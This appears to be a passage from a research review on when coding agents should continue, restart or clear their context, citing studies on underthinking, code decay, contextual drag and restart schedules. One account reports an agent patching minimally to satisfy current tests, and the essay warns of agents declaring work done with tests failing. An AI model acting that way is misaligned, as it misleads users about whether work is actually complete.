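Before researchers measured abandonment in long agent runs, they found similar behavior in models' reasoning. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out long chains of thought before answering. On hard mathematics problems, these models often switched to a new idea, with a word such as "alternatively", before developing the last one. The researchers called this underthinking. When the models answered incorrectly, they used 225% more tokens and switched ideas 418% more often than when they answered correctly.

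Frequent switching might only show that a problem is hard and that the model has no good idea. To find out, the researchers had two other models judge whether each abandoned idea could have led to the correct answer. They then measured underthinking as the share of a wrong answer that came after its first correct idea, averaged over $N$ wrong answers:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{T_i - C_i}{T_i}.$$

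Here $T_i$ is the length of wrong answer $i$ in tokens, and $C_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct idea. If the answer has no correct idea, $C_i$ equals $T_i$ and the answer contributes zero. In one example, the first correct idea ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, which gives a score of about 0.946.

More than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one idea that the judges rated correct. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a check by Wang and colleagues, the judging method mistakenly approved about 18% of wrong ideas even though the judges had the correct answer. If those errors were independent, a response with six wrong ideas would have a 70% chance of having at least one approved, and the example response contained 25 ideas.

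A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers made the model less likely to generate words that signal a switch, and accuracy improved without retraining, so at least some of the switching was harmful. They tested this on only one open model, QwQ-32B-Preview.

Later work confirmed the pattern and looked for better remedies. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that premature switching was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers, and aimed to get models to explore promising ideas more deeply. *SteadyThought* (2026) trains models to stay with promising ideas and reports shorter reasoning at the same accuracy, so its main benefit is using fewer tokens.

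Switching ideas in a chain of thought is also easier to undo than abandoning an agent's work. The earlier idea is still in the text, so the model can return to it, whereas an agent that reverts its files may have to rebuild them. Underthinking is a reason to suspect that models can leave good approaches too soon, but we can't infer from it how often agents delete good work.

### One model, opposite errors

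No model in these studies consistently quits early or consistently persists. Anthropic and Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapping up work early near its supposed context limit, but it almost never abandoned its first choice in the fishing game. GPT-5 persisted longer than people did in that game, while its successor, GPT-5.5, itself ended nearly all of its AutoLab runs.

After ten prefilled dead-end steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched its line of search in about 93% of trials, yet it almost never stopped querying a broken tool. Finding a new query and deciding to stop searching appear to be different skills. Claude Sonnet 5 did comparatively well at both, switching in 92% of the dead-end trials and responding at least partly to the evidence when the tool was broken. Among the open models, Qwen3-Next was by far the most likely to stay on a prefilled dead end, while the smaller Qwen3-8B moved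 to a backup tool immediately when its prompt described one.

Whether agents quit too early or persist too long depends largely on which the setting makes easier. Search agents can always send another query, and most of them do. On AutoLab and FrontierSWE, agents can stop by submitting their work, and they often do so with hours left. A general instruction to persist might therefore help GPT-5.5 on a long engineering task but further worsen Haiku's behavior when its search tool is broken.

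The closest evidence for the coding agent at step 40, with two failed fixes and half its tests passing, comes from the long engineering tasks. Agents on those tasks were more likely to submit work and then stop too early than to give up while making no progress. If the same holds for smaller coding jobs, the agent will probably try a third fix, and the danger is that it will submit that fix and declare the job done while tests are still failing.

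## Is messy work a good reason to start over?

By step 40, the agent in the running example has a tangled diff and a conversation that contains two failed fixes. Messy code can make every further change harder, but replacing it means writing the useful parts again. A messy conversation can lead the model to repeat its earlier mistakes, and the harness can clear it without changing any files. An agent may therefore have good reason to start a new conversation but keep its code, or to replace its code but keep the conversation.

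### How code decays as agents extend it

The most direct evidence on messy code comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend programs they wrote themselves. Its 36 problems contain 196 stages. At the first stage, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later stage, it receives new requirements and the files it left behind, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The requirements describe only the program's outward behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design and starts each later stage from it.

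One problem asks for a code search tool that handles only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python-specific logic into the whole first version will have to rework much of it later.

The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function $f$ gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity $CC(f)$, which counts the independent paths through it, and its number of lines $SLOC(f)$:

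$$m(f) = CC(f)\sqrt{SLOC(f)}, \qquad \text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10} m(f)}{\sum_{f} m(f)}.$$

Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and eight functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160, the small ones have 20 each, and the erosion is 0.5.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth stage, the function had 240 lines, and the agent had replaced the library with handwritten code containing two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Erosion also rose in human projects, but less often, at 53% of the open-source Python projects used for comparison.

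Agents also passed all the core tests less often, in 64.6% of first stages but only 35.5% of last stages. These tests cover behavior that the requirements state explicitly. The average cost of a stage more than doubled. Erosion barely predicted whether an agent would pass the next stage (the correlation was −0.018). Program length was a somewhat better predictor (−0.212), and it also predicted the next stage's cost better than erosion did (0.502 versus 0.167). Much of the decline may reflect larger programs and harder late stages rather than the mess.

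Asking for cleaner code didn't help agents pass more tests either. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it solved completely fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The same prompt didn't raise that share for two other OpenAI models. The extra instructions may have distracted the models, so this doesn't prove that mess is harmless. Orlanski and colleagues never had an agent rewrite its program at a late stage, which would directly test whether starting over helps.

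A lack of test results may do more damage than messy code. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), seven open-weight models built a web server and then changed it up to 100 times in a row. Without test results, no model averaged more than about six rounds before its server failed a test. When the harness reported the failures and allowed two retries per round, agents got through up to 12 times as many rounds. Each retry continued from the existing code, so these gains came from repair. The agent in the running example can already run its tests, which is a reason to try repairing its diff before deleting it.

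### Patching when the design needs rework

Agents can also keep code they should replace. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* is an academic's account of using Claude Opus 4.5 and, occasionally, Codex to analyze programs in a specialized language. The author says Claude was often in "close the issue" mode, looking for the smallest patch that would satisfy the current tests.

The parser is the clearest example. The agent used simple text patterns to classify words, and when these weren't enough it added more rules, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. When asked for the root cause of a bug, it could sometimes find one, but it often replied that a proper fix was a lot of work and that it would rather make the simplest change. It rarely chose to rework the parser, but it did so efficiently when the author outlined a better design.

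This is one person's experience, and the opposite complaint, that agents back out all their work, also comes from one programmer's blog post. Counting how often agents revert or rewrite their own edits would help settle which habit is more common, but *SlopCodeBench* doesn't provide that count. It reports that the number of lines changed, relative to the size of the program, fell from 97.4% in the early stages to 29.5% in the late ones, but this figure doesn't show how many of the changes undid earlier work.

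### The old argument over rewrites

Programmers argued about when to discard code long before AI agents wrote any. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks advised teams to plan to throw one version away, because a team building a new kind of system learns from its first attempt what it should have built. Joel Spolsky (2000) argued that a company should never rewrite its software from scratch. He thought old code looks worse than it is because code is harder to read than to write.

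The standard warning against starting over is Netscape. In *When the Harness Is a Mess, Restart*, guanjiawei, a programmer who works with agents, recounts how the company decided to rewrite its browser, went three years without a major release and lost the market to Internet Explorer. guanjiawei argues that agents overturn Spolsky's rule against rewriting code from scratch because a rebuild now takes half a day.

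The argument is based on a project in which an agent was building an inference engine, the software that runs a trained model. By the third week, the folder held experimental scripts from seven or eight directions, and results were scattered across a dozen documents. The agent spent much of each session working out where it had left off. guanjiawei opened a new folder and a new conversation, wrote down a single goal and a path to it, and estimates that the agent then worked three to five times as effectively. But the restart changed the code, the conversation and the instructions at once, so the single goal may have helped more than the new folder.

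Spolsky's argument depends partly on the effort of writing code, which has fallen sharply. His point about reading code still applies, though for a different reason. An agent reads quickly but forgets, so in a new session it comes to its own code much as a newly hired programmer would. An odd-looking line may be clutter, or it may fix a bug that the agent spent an hour finding in an earlier session. Being able to rewrite the line easily doesn't help the agent work out why it is there.

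Starting over is less risky when the project has good tests. If a rewrite passes tests that cover the old bugs, it has probably kept the fixes that matter. Without such tests, an agent could write a tidier program and not notice what it had broken.

Brooks assumed that the people who threw away the first version would remember it. An agent that restarts without its earlier context loses the lessons along with the code, so it gains nothing from having built the first version. His advice suits an agent only if the lessons are carried over. guanjiawei also recommends carrying them over, by writing earlier conclusions and pitfalls into documents before the restart.

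Together, these premises make a stronger case for rewriting code that is recent, short and well tested than for rewriting code with a long history. Forty steps of edits are recent and probably short, so the agent in the running example would lose little hidden knowledge by replacing them. Its main loss would be the steps it would use to get half the tests passing again.

Anthropic describes a case in which discarding finished work seems to have helped. One agent designed web pages, while a second examined each version in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique. Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds, and after each round the first agent had to decide whether to refine its current direction or switch to a different one. For a Dutch art museum, it had produced a polished, dark-themed page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it scrapped that approach and built a three-dimensional gallery with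 art on the walls and doorways between rooms.

The engineer who ran the experiment called the result a creative leap of a kind they hadn't seen from a single attempt. But they didn't publish scores for the two versions, and in other runs they sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. The ninth page was also tidy. The agent abandoned its design because a different idea looked more promising, and its instructions had told it to consider doing so. Starting over carried little risk, since no other software depended on the page. The example supports looking for a better direction after several rounds of feedback, but it is little evidence for or against rewriting untidy code that half works.

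### How errors in a conversation breed more errors

A language model learns largely by predicting how a text continues. If its context is full of its own mistakes, another mistake may be a likely continuation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model received a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

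The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They judged each addition separately, so a wrong total from an earlier turn didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The largest models were almost perfect after 100 turns when the history was correct, but they also did worse when it contained errors. Errors in the history therefore reduce accuracy separately from its length, and larger models had mostly overcome only the effect of length.

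Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every previous answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. A model without such reasoning did better when shown only the most recent turns. That remedy suits a running total, where the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, better than a coding task, where an early discovery may matter much later.

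Models also do worse when users give requirements a piece at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a complete answer too soon and then rely on it.

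Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Scores in the best conversations fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst conversations for the same instruction more than doubled. This somewhat favors restarting, because a model that fails in one conversation may well succeed in another.

Another test by Laban and colleagues comes close to isolating the harm done by the earlier conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the requirements in pieces. It scored 76.6 when all the requirements were repeated at the end of the same conversation, and 90.9 when it received them in one message with no earlier conversation. The 14-point difference between the last two scores suggests that GPT-4o's earlier replies were still lowering its score after it had all the information.

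The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found that the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python tasks. The researchers recommend opening a new conversation when one goes wrong, ideally with a summary of all the requests. A coding agent usually gets its whole task at the start, so its losses may be smaller.

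### Does it help to see the failed attempt?

Two failed fixes are more like two wrong drafts than like requirements that arrive slowly. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems along with one or two incorrect solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On a set of hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the score of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, from 51.9% to 17.5%. On the same problems, GPT-5 barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro didn't change. GPT-5 lost about six points on the 2025 problems.

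Labeling the draft as wrong didn't solve the problem for the open models. In an arithmetic puzzle, attempts made after seeing the wrong draft were still closer to it in structure than attempts made without it. When gpt-oss-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell, but taking the most common answer from several independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

The same pattern appears in small coding models. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), models given their own failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. Asking them to reflect on the failure reduced the copying, but in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reflection still did 6.1 percentage points worse than a fresh attempt. In a 7-billion-parameter model, reflection only matched the fresh attempt while using 2.5 times as many output tokens.

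Most of the large effects come from small or older models. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks whose requirements were spread over many messages. They took finished conversations, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was a smaller change than opening a new conversation with one complete request, because the requirements were still spread over many messages.

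The average is small, but a few replies are harmful. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had clearly gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. That percentage is probably too high, because each replacement also gives the model another chance to answer well by luck. As a control, they replayed a subset of conversations with Qwen3-14B unedited, and found that the edits brought some gain beyond luck. Clearing everything is therefore a crude remedy, since it removes many harmless or useful replies to get rid of a few bad ones.

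### Cleaning the conversation but not the files

An agent that clears its conversation still has to work with any changes its earlier mistakes made to the files. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the conversation and the files don't match in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In their main experiment, agents filled in a grid by looking up values with tools. The researchers paused 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The researchers measured the share of the next two or three unresolved squares that held the right value at the end.

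The models got 50% right with the history unedited. Their score fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. It rose to 66% when the researchers left the error visible and added a note giving the correct value and warning that the grid was still wrong. With a note of the same length but no useful content, the models got 51% right.

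The helpful note contained the answer, which an agent's own handoff note often can't. In a separate test, a warning that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. The two main edits also appeared to come from different sources, the note from the user and the false entry from the agent. Still, the drop to 44% shows that a tidy history can be worse than a messy one if it hides a problem that still exists.

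Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar effect in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. When a database change hadn't taken effect, the two models finished 45% of tasks if the history contained a failure report and 28% if it contained a success report. When the change had taken effect, they did better with a success report, finishing 49% of tasks compared with 38% with a failure report.

If the agent at step 40 clears the conversation before dealing with its leftover edits, the agent in the next session may mistake them for part of the solution. It would be safer to remove the edits from the abandoned approach while the agent can still identify them, or to list them in the handoff note as unfinished work.

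## When does starting over beat carrying on?

At step 40, the agent in the running example can use its remaining 60 steps to continue with the code it has or to start over. The continuation value, $V$, is the probability that the current run succeeds if it continues. The restart value, $R$, is the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds in the same 60 steps. If success is all that matters, the agent should restart when $R$ exceeds $V$.

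Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define both quantities for a run with a total budget of $B$ steps. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, then

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B-t \text{ steps left}), \qquad R(B-t) = \Pr(\text{a fresh attempt succeeds within } B-t \text{ steps}).$$

$V$ depends on what this run has done, while $R$ depends only on the task, the agent and the number of steps left. Shen and colleagues place the restart point at the first step where $R$ exceeds $V$ by a chosen margin. The margin makes sense because anyone applying the rule has only estimates of $V$ and $R$.

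The agent's usual success rate can be higher than $R$, because a new attempt would have only the remaining steps. Suppose ten earlier attempts at the task, each allowed 100 steps, produced six successes, and only three of those took 60 steps or fewer. At step 40 of a new run, 60 steps remain, so $R$ is about 0.3, not 0.6. $R$ keeps falling as the run goes on, even if nothing goes wrong. $V$ is harder to estimate, because doing so requires resuming the same run many times from the same point.

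### Low odds of success are not enough

A run may have a low $V$ because it has gone wrong or because the task is too hard for the agent. In the second case, $R is also low, and restarting gains little or nothing. An agent with a $V$ of 0.10 and an $R$ of 0.05 should carry on, even though the run will probably fail.

Attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so starting over often doesn't change the result. Shen and colleagues had an agent try each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 of them never. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes, which gives a second attempt a good chance of ending differently from the first. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly results cluster by task in a much larger collection of runs. On a scale where 1 means that every attempt at a task has the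 same result, they found at least 0.71 for all four combinations of model and harness.

### Two agents that look the same at step 20

The history of a run may not show whether carrying on or starting over is better. For example, an agent with a budget of 60 steps may have worked for 20 without finishing, with no other informative evidence from the run.

Whether an agent should start over depends on when attempts tend to finish. If 40% of attempts finish by step 20 and the rest never finish, an agent still working after step 20 should restart. Three independent attempts of 20 steps each give a $1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$ probability of at least one success, while one attempt of 60 steps succeeds with probability 0.4. If every attempt instead takes 21 steps, an agent that always restarts after step 20 never finishes, though it would have succeeded with one more step.

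Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give the general formula. Let $F(c)$ be the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds within $c$ steps. If the agent restarts every $c$ steps, a budget of $B$ steps holds $q$ full attempts and a last one of $r$ steps, so that $B = qc + r$. With independent attempts and free restarts, the probability of success is

$$P_c(B) = 1 - (1-F(c))^q\,(1-F(r)).$$

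A proof shows that no cutoff shorter than the budget is always better than an uninterrupted run, because some tasks take one step longer than the cutoff allows. An uninterrupted run is also not always better than a cutoff that leaves room for at least two full attempts, since quick restarts work better on some tasks.

Choosing at random between continuing and restarting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the total budget is 40 steps, leaving 20 at step 20. If attempts either finish early or never finish, continuing fails and a restart succeeds 40% of the time. If every attempt takes 21 steps, continuing always succeeds and a restart fails. By Jain and Vedam's argument, a controller that can't tell these cases apart will have a success rate at least 29 percentage points below that of the best choice in one of them, whatever probability it assigns to restarting. To tell them apart, it needs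 a new observation or prior knowledge of how long such tasks take, since thinking more about the same history can't help.

Between these extremes, the choice can make no difference at all. Suppose an unfinished attempt has the same chance of finishing, $\lambda$, at every step. With 60 steps left,

$$V = 1-(1-\lambda)^{60} = R.$$

If $\lambda$ is 2%, both are about 70%. The steps already taken neither help nor hurt, so restarting changes nothing if the new attempt can use every remaining step. But a new attempt usually needs some of those steps for setup. If it needs ten steps to read the code before it has any chance of finishing, only 50 useful steps remain and $R$ falls to about 64%.

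Restarting therefore helps only if an attempt's chance of finishing declines as it goes on, because the longer it has lasted, the more likely it is to be one of the bad ones. For work without a deadline, *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) gives the classical condition that restarting can help if, at some point, the expected remaining time exceeds the expected time of a fresh attempt. The study found that this condition held at most of the possible cutoffs when training small neural networks on a medical database. The training times were heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs took far longer than the rest.

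A coding agent's chance of finishing may rise and then fall. Early on, it is very unlikely to finish because it still has to find the relevant code. Later, it may be close to a solution or stuck on a wrong idea. Restarting during the early search discards that preparation just before the agent could use it.

### A schedule for unknown tasks

In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out how to restart Las Vegas algorithms, which never return a wrong answer but whose running time is random and unknown. In *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts*, Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) illustrate the possible gain with a program that finishes within one second 1% of the time and otherwise runs forever. Restarting it every second reduces the expected time to 100 seconds.

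If the distribution of running times is known, the best plan uses the same cutoff for every attempt. A failed attempt provides no new information, and the next one is independent of it, so the second attempt presents the same problem as the first. If the distribution is unknown, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman recommend attempts of these lengths:

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$$

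The schedule is a list of attempt lengths, which grows by repeating the whole list so far and then adding double its largest number. The first 15 attempts are eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets eight units of time in total. The schedule divides time evenly among the lengths because nobody knows which one suits the program.

If the best fixed cutoff takes an expected time of $\ell^*$, the Luby schedule takes at most on the order of $\ell^* \log \ell^*$. No schedule that works for every distribution can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor.

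This guarantee covers the average time to success when the program can run for as long as it needs, not the probability of success before a deadline. With a unit of one step, the longest attempt that fits into 60 steps is eight steps long, so an agent that always needs 21 steps would always miss a 60-step deadline. Its first long enough attempt, of 32 steps, would start only after 160 steps, so the agent would finish at step 181 instead of step 21. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) gives such fixed running times as an example of when the original program is faster than the schedule. Amato and colleagues likewise found no benefit in a robot-planning task where running times varied little.

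A fixed cutoff is also harder to justify when the budget is limited. *Optimal Schedules for Parallelizing Anytime Algorithms* (2011) points out that the classical restart strategy is optimal only when the supply of identical runs is unlimited. An agent with 60 steps left has room for perhaps one or two serious attempts.

When a task's difficulty is unknown, a failed attempt is also evidence that the task is hard. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) considered problems that share one budget. Another attempt at a problem the model has failed is worth less than a first attempt at a new one, because the failed problem is more likely to be hard. They proved that the best plan with independent attempts is to try every unsolved problem once, then start another round with those that remain. The method needs a way to check answers, though the checker may make some mistakes.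 An agent with a queue of issues may therefore do best to spend its remaining 60 steps on a different one.

### The schedule in a language-model search

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) tested the Luby schedule on a language model. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs to control a simulated steel-rolling mill. In each iteration, the model proposed three strategies, chose one, wrote it as code and received detailed results from the simulator. The researchers made 52 independent runs of up to 30 iterations each, for 730 iterations in all.

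When the researchers compared ways of dividing a whole budget, runs of 10 to 20 iterations did about as well as the best division they could find in hindsight. Two other results seem to favor very short runs. Half the runs found their best program by the fourth iteration, and for the first few iterations, a fresh run offered a larger expected gain on the next iteration than continuing did. But neither result accounts for how improvements built on each other in later iterations. $V$ and $R$ therefore have to cover all the remaining budget, because an agent that compared only the next few steps would restart too often.

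Siboni and colleagues then ran a Luby schedule with a unit of five iterations, which gave 15 runs and 160 iterations in total. The best program scored 51.6, compared with 55.5 for the best from the original 730 iterations. To estimate how many iterations it takes to reach a given score, they simulated 20,000 such campaigns from the recorded runs. The Luby schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best fixed cutoff, depending on the score, and up to 2.8 times as many with a unit of one iteration. The schedule can be used without knowing the right cutoff, but the number of iterations it needs still depends on choosing a sensible unit.

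The evidence comes from one model and one simulator, and the researchers had stopped some of the original runs early, more often when a run was doing poorly. Restarting was also unusually safe because the search kept the best program from any run, whereas a coding agent that restarts cold loses its half-finished solution.

### What an alarm is worth

A monitor could improve on a fixed schedule by raising an alarm only when it predicts that a run will fail. Let $\tau$ be the share of failing runs it catches and $\phi$ its false-positive rate, the share of otherwise successful runs it stops. Jain and Vedam calculate how the success rate changes if every alarm triggers a cold restart.

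A share $1-V$ of runs would fail if they continued. The monitor catches $\tau$ of them, and a fresh attempt rescues $R$ of those. A share $V$ would have succeeded. The monitor wrongly stops $\phi$ of them, and the replacement then fails with probability $1-R$. The gain is the difference:

$$G = (1-V)\,\tau R - V\phi\,(1-R).$$

With $V = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $\phi = 0.1$, the monitor correctly classifies 90% of runs, and the formula reduces to $G = 0.5R - 0.05$. At this fixed accuracy, the gain depends only on $R$, the success rate of fresh attempts. Out of 100 runs, the monitor stops 45 that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If $R$ is 0, the agent loses those five successes, so the gain is −5 percentage points. If $R$ is 0.1, the 50 restarts produce five successes and the gain is zero. If $R$ is 0.8, they produce 40 successes, for a net gain of 35 points.

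More generally, the alarms help only if

$$R > \frac{V\phi}{(1-V)\tau + V\phi}.$$

With $V = 0.5$ and $R = 0.8$, restarting every run without a monitor would gain 30 of the 35 points. The monitor contributes most when carrying on and restarting are equally good on average. If $V$ and $R$ are both 0.5, restarting every run gains nothing, while restarting only on alarms gains 20 points. An evaluation of a monitor should therefore compare it with whichever works better, restarting every run or restarting none.

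The formula assumes that the monitor uses no resources, that the restart returns everything to its original state, and that the fresh attempt is independent of the old one. It also applies to one task at a time. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half. Averaged over all tasks, $V$ and $R$ are both 0.5, so the formula gives the same 20-point gain, but the true gain is zero. Restarting never changes the outcome, because the agent will fail again on any task where the monitor was right to stop it and succeed on any task where the monitor was wrong. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but the results from Shen and colleagues' 150 tasks come fairly close.

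### A cutoff that helped one model and hurt another

Jain and Vedam also tested restarts on real coding tasks, with 194 model runs on 19 SWE-bench Verified issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. After each of the agent's actions, they ran the hidden tests on a copy of the code and recorded when it first passed. The agent never saw these results.

GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each made five attempts at seven issues, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. The researchers then calculated how each model would have done under different cutoffs. With a cutoff of 16, for example, a model that hasn't succeeded after 16 calls starts over with the remaining 14. They then fixed the cutoff in advance and repeated the calculation with new attempts by Luna on 12 more issues.

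| Model and issues | Attempts | Restart after 16 calls | One attempt of 30 calls | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, first seven issues | 35 | 85.14% | 82.86% | +2.29 |
| DeepSeek, same seven issues | 35 | 26.29% | 68.57% | −42.29 |
| Luna, seven new issues | 35 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Luna, five harder issues | 25 | 0% | 4% | −4 |
| Luna, all 19 issues | 95 | 68.21% | 68.42% | −0.21 |

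DeepSeek lost so much because it works more slowly. On four of the seven issues, none of its successful attempts finished before call 19. It also took longer to solve issues that Luna usually finished in fewer than ten calls. A cutoff chosen for one model can therefore badly hurt another's results on the same tasks. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar finding from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, where the best number of independent attempts within a fixed number of hours depends on the agent.

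Luna's gain of 2.29 points comes from a single failed attempt. On one issue, four of the five attempts had succeeded by call 9, and the fifth was still going at call 16. Starting it over would have worked about four times in five. Because it was one of five attempts on one of seven issues, the gain in average success is $\frac{1}{7} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{4}{5}$, or 2.29%. When the researchers chose the cutoff from six issues and applied it to the seventh, Luna's average success fell to 75.54%, below the 82.86% from continuing.

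Results on the new issues show why restarting helped so little. Luna solved all the ordinary issues by call 15, so the cutoff never applied. On the harder ones, it succeeded once in 25 attempts, at call 23. Many failing runs could have been stopped, but no fresh attempt had succeeded within 14 calls. The researchers estimated that restarting at call 16 would have gained nothing, even with a perfect monitor, on the new issues or for DeepSeek on the original ones.

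Luby schedules did worse. With the ones Jain and Vedam tried, Luna scored between 45.72% and 67.40% on the first seven issues. DeepSeek scored zero because no attempt in any of the schedules was long enough for it to finish.

### How much data a restart decision needs

The averages in the table could hide individual cases in which a restart was clearly right. Jain and Vedam looked for such cases by comparing $V$ and $R$ for each combination of issue and model at six points between call 4 and call 24. In 53 of the 156 comparisons, every attempt had already ended, which left 103 with at least one attempt still running.

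For each of the 103 comparisons, they calculated a range of plausible values for $V$ and another for $R$, widening the ranges to account for 156 simultaneous comparisons. They certified restarting only if the whole range for $R$ lay above the range for $V$, and continuing only if it lay entirely below. None of the comparisons met either condition.

This result was almost inevitable with at most five attempts behind each estimate. By the same method, a researcher would need 42 failures without a success to show that a single probability is below 10%, or 90 when making all 156 comparisons. A handful of past runs provides little evidence about one decision, so the result doesn't show that continuing and restarting are equally good. Few developers run the same issue even five times. Pooling similar tasks would need less data, but it brings back the problem of averaging over easy and hard ones.

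### More time, a fresh context and old patches

Jain and Vedam also tried alternatives to a cold restart on four hard issues that Luna had failed to solve in five attempts each. They first doubled the call limit to 60. One of 20 new attempts succeeded, at call 17, which was within the original limit of 30. Seventeen ended because the model gave three invalid tool responses in a row, mostly late in the run.

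Here restarts did seem to help. The researchers calculated that two attempts of 30 calls would succeed 9% of the time, compared with 5% for one attempt of 60. But a policy that restarted only after the model had broken down in this way also reached 9%, so the whole gain came from reusing the calls left over from runs that had broken down, and stopping runs that were still working added nothing.

The next test was a context reset, in which the harness responded to three invalid responses by starting a new conversation with the original issue and a short automatic summary of which files had changed. This ended the breakdowns, but none of the 20 treated runs solved its issue, compared with one of 20 untreated runs. The average cost rose by 56.7% because runs that would have ended early now used all their calls. A messy conversation was therefore probably not the main obstacle on these issues.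 Any wrong edits remained after the reset, and the summary did not explain what had failed or why.

Finally, the researchers tried to reuse 38 failed patches. They merged pairs of patches for the same issue wherever the edits didn't conflict and tested 19 of the combinations, none of which passed. They also gave Luna one 12-call attempt per issue, starting from clean code, and showed it all the failed patches, labeled as such. All four attempts failed. This test is weak evidence, since no ordinary attempt at these issues had succeeded within 12 calls either.

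All 19 issues come from one project, and most of the experiments used one model with a minimal harness. The researchers also counted a run as successful as soon as its code passed the hidden tests, whereas an agent in practice has to recognize that it has finished. The experiments are better evidence against a universal cutoff than against restarts in general. Shen and colleagues found that restarting based on a run's measured $V$ can raise success, but measuring $V$ takes hundreds of extra runs.

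### Cold restarts in 147,002 runs

Srinivasan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with far more data. They took 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents and calculated what would have happened if some of them had restarted after 20,000 tokens. For each restart, they substituted a randomly chosen recorded attempt at the same task. The two attempts shared a limit of between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens.

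Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens than restarting in 216 of 224 combinations of model, harness, token limit and stopping rule. Seven combinations were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting raised the share of tasks solved by less than 0.01 percentage points and used slightly more tokens. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, one agent solved 28.71% of tasks by continuing and 20.66% when it restarted the half of its runs that looked least promising.

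Srinivasan and colleagues give two reasons. A replacement has only 55,000 tokens left, so it fails on any task that it would need between 55,000 and 75,000 to solve. It also uses some of those tokens to explore code that the first attempt had already explored. Under the two tightest limits, 91–100% of runs were too long to fit in the remaining tokens.

Half the stopping rules stopped runs at random, and the others used predictions that could barely separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The study therefore shows that restarting without a good prediction is a bad idea under a tight limit, but a rule with a good estimate of $V$ might do better. The researchers also counted each token in a run only once, however many times the model had to read it, which understates how much money a long run costs.

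### The price of a long run

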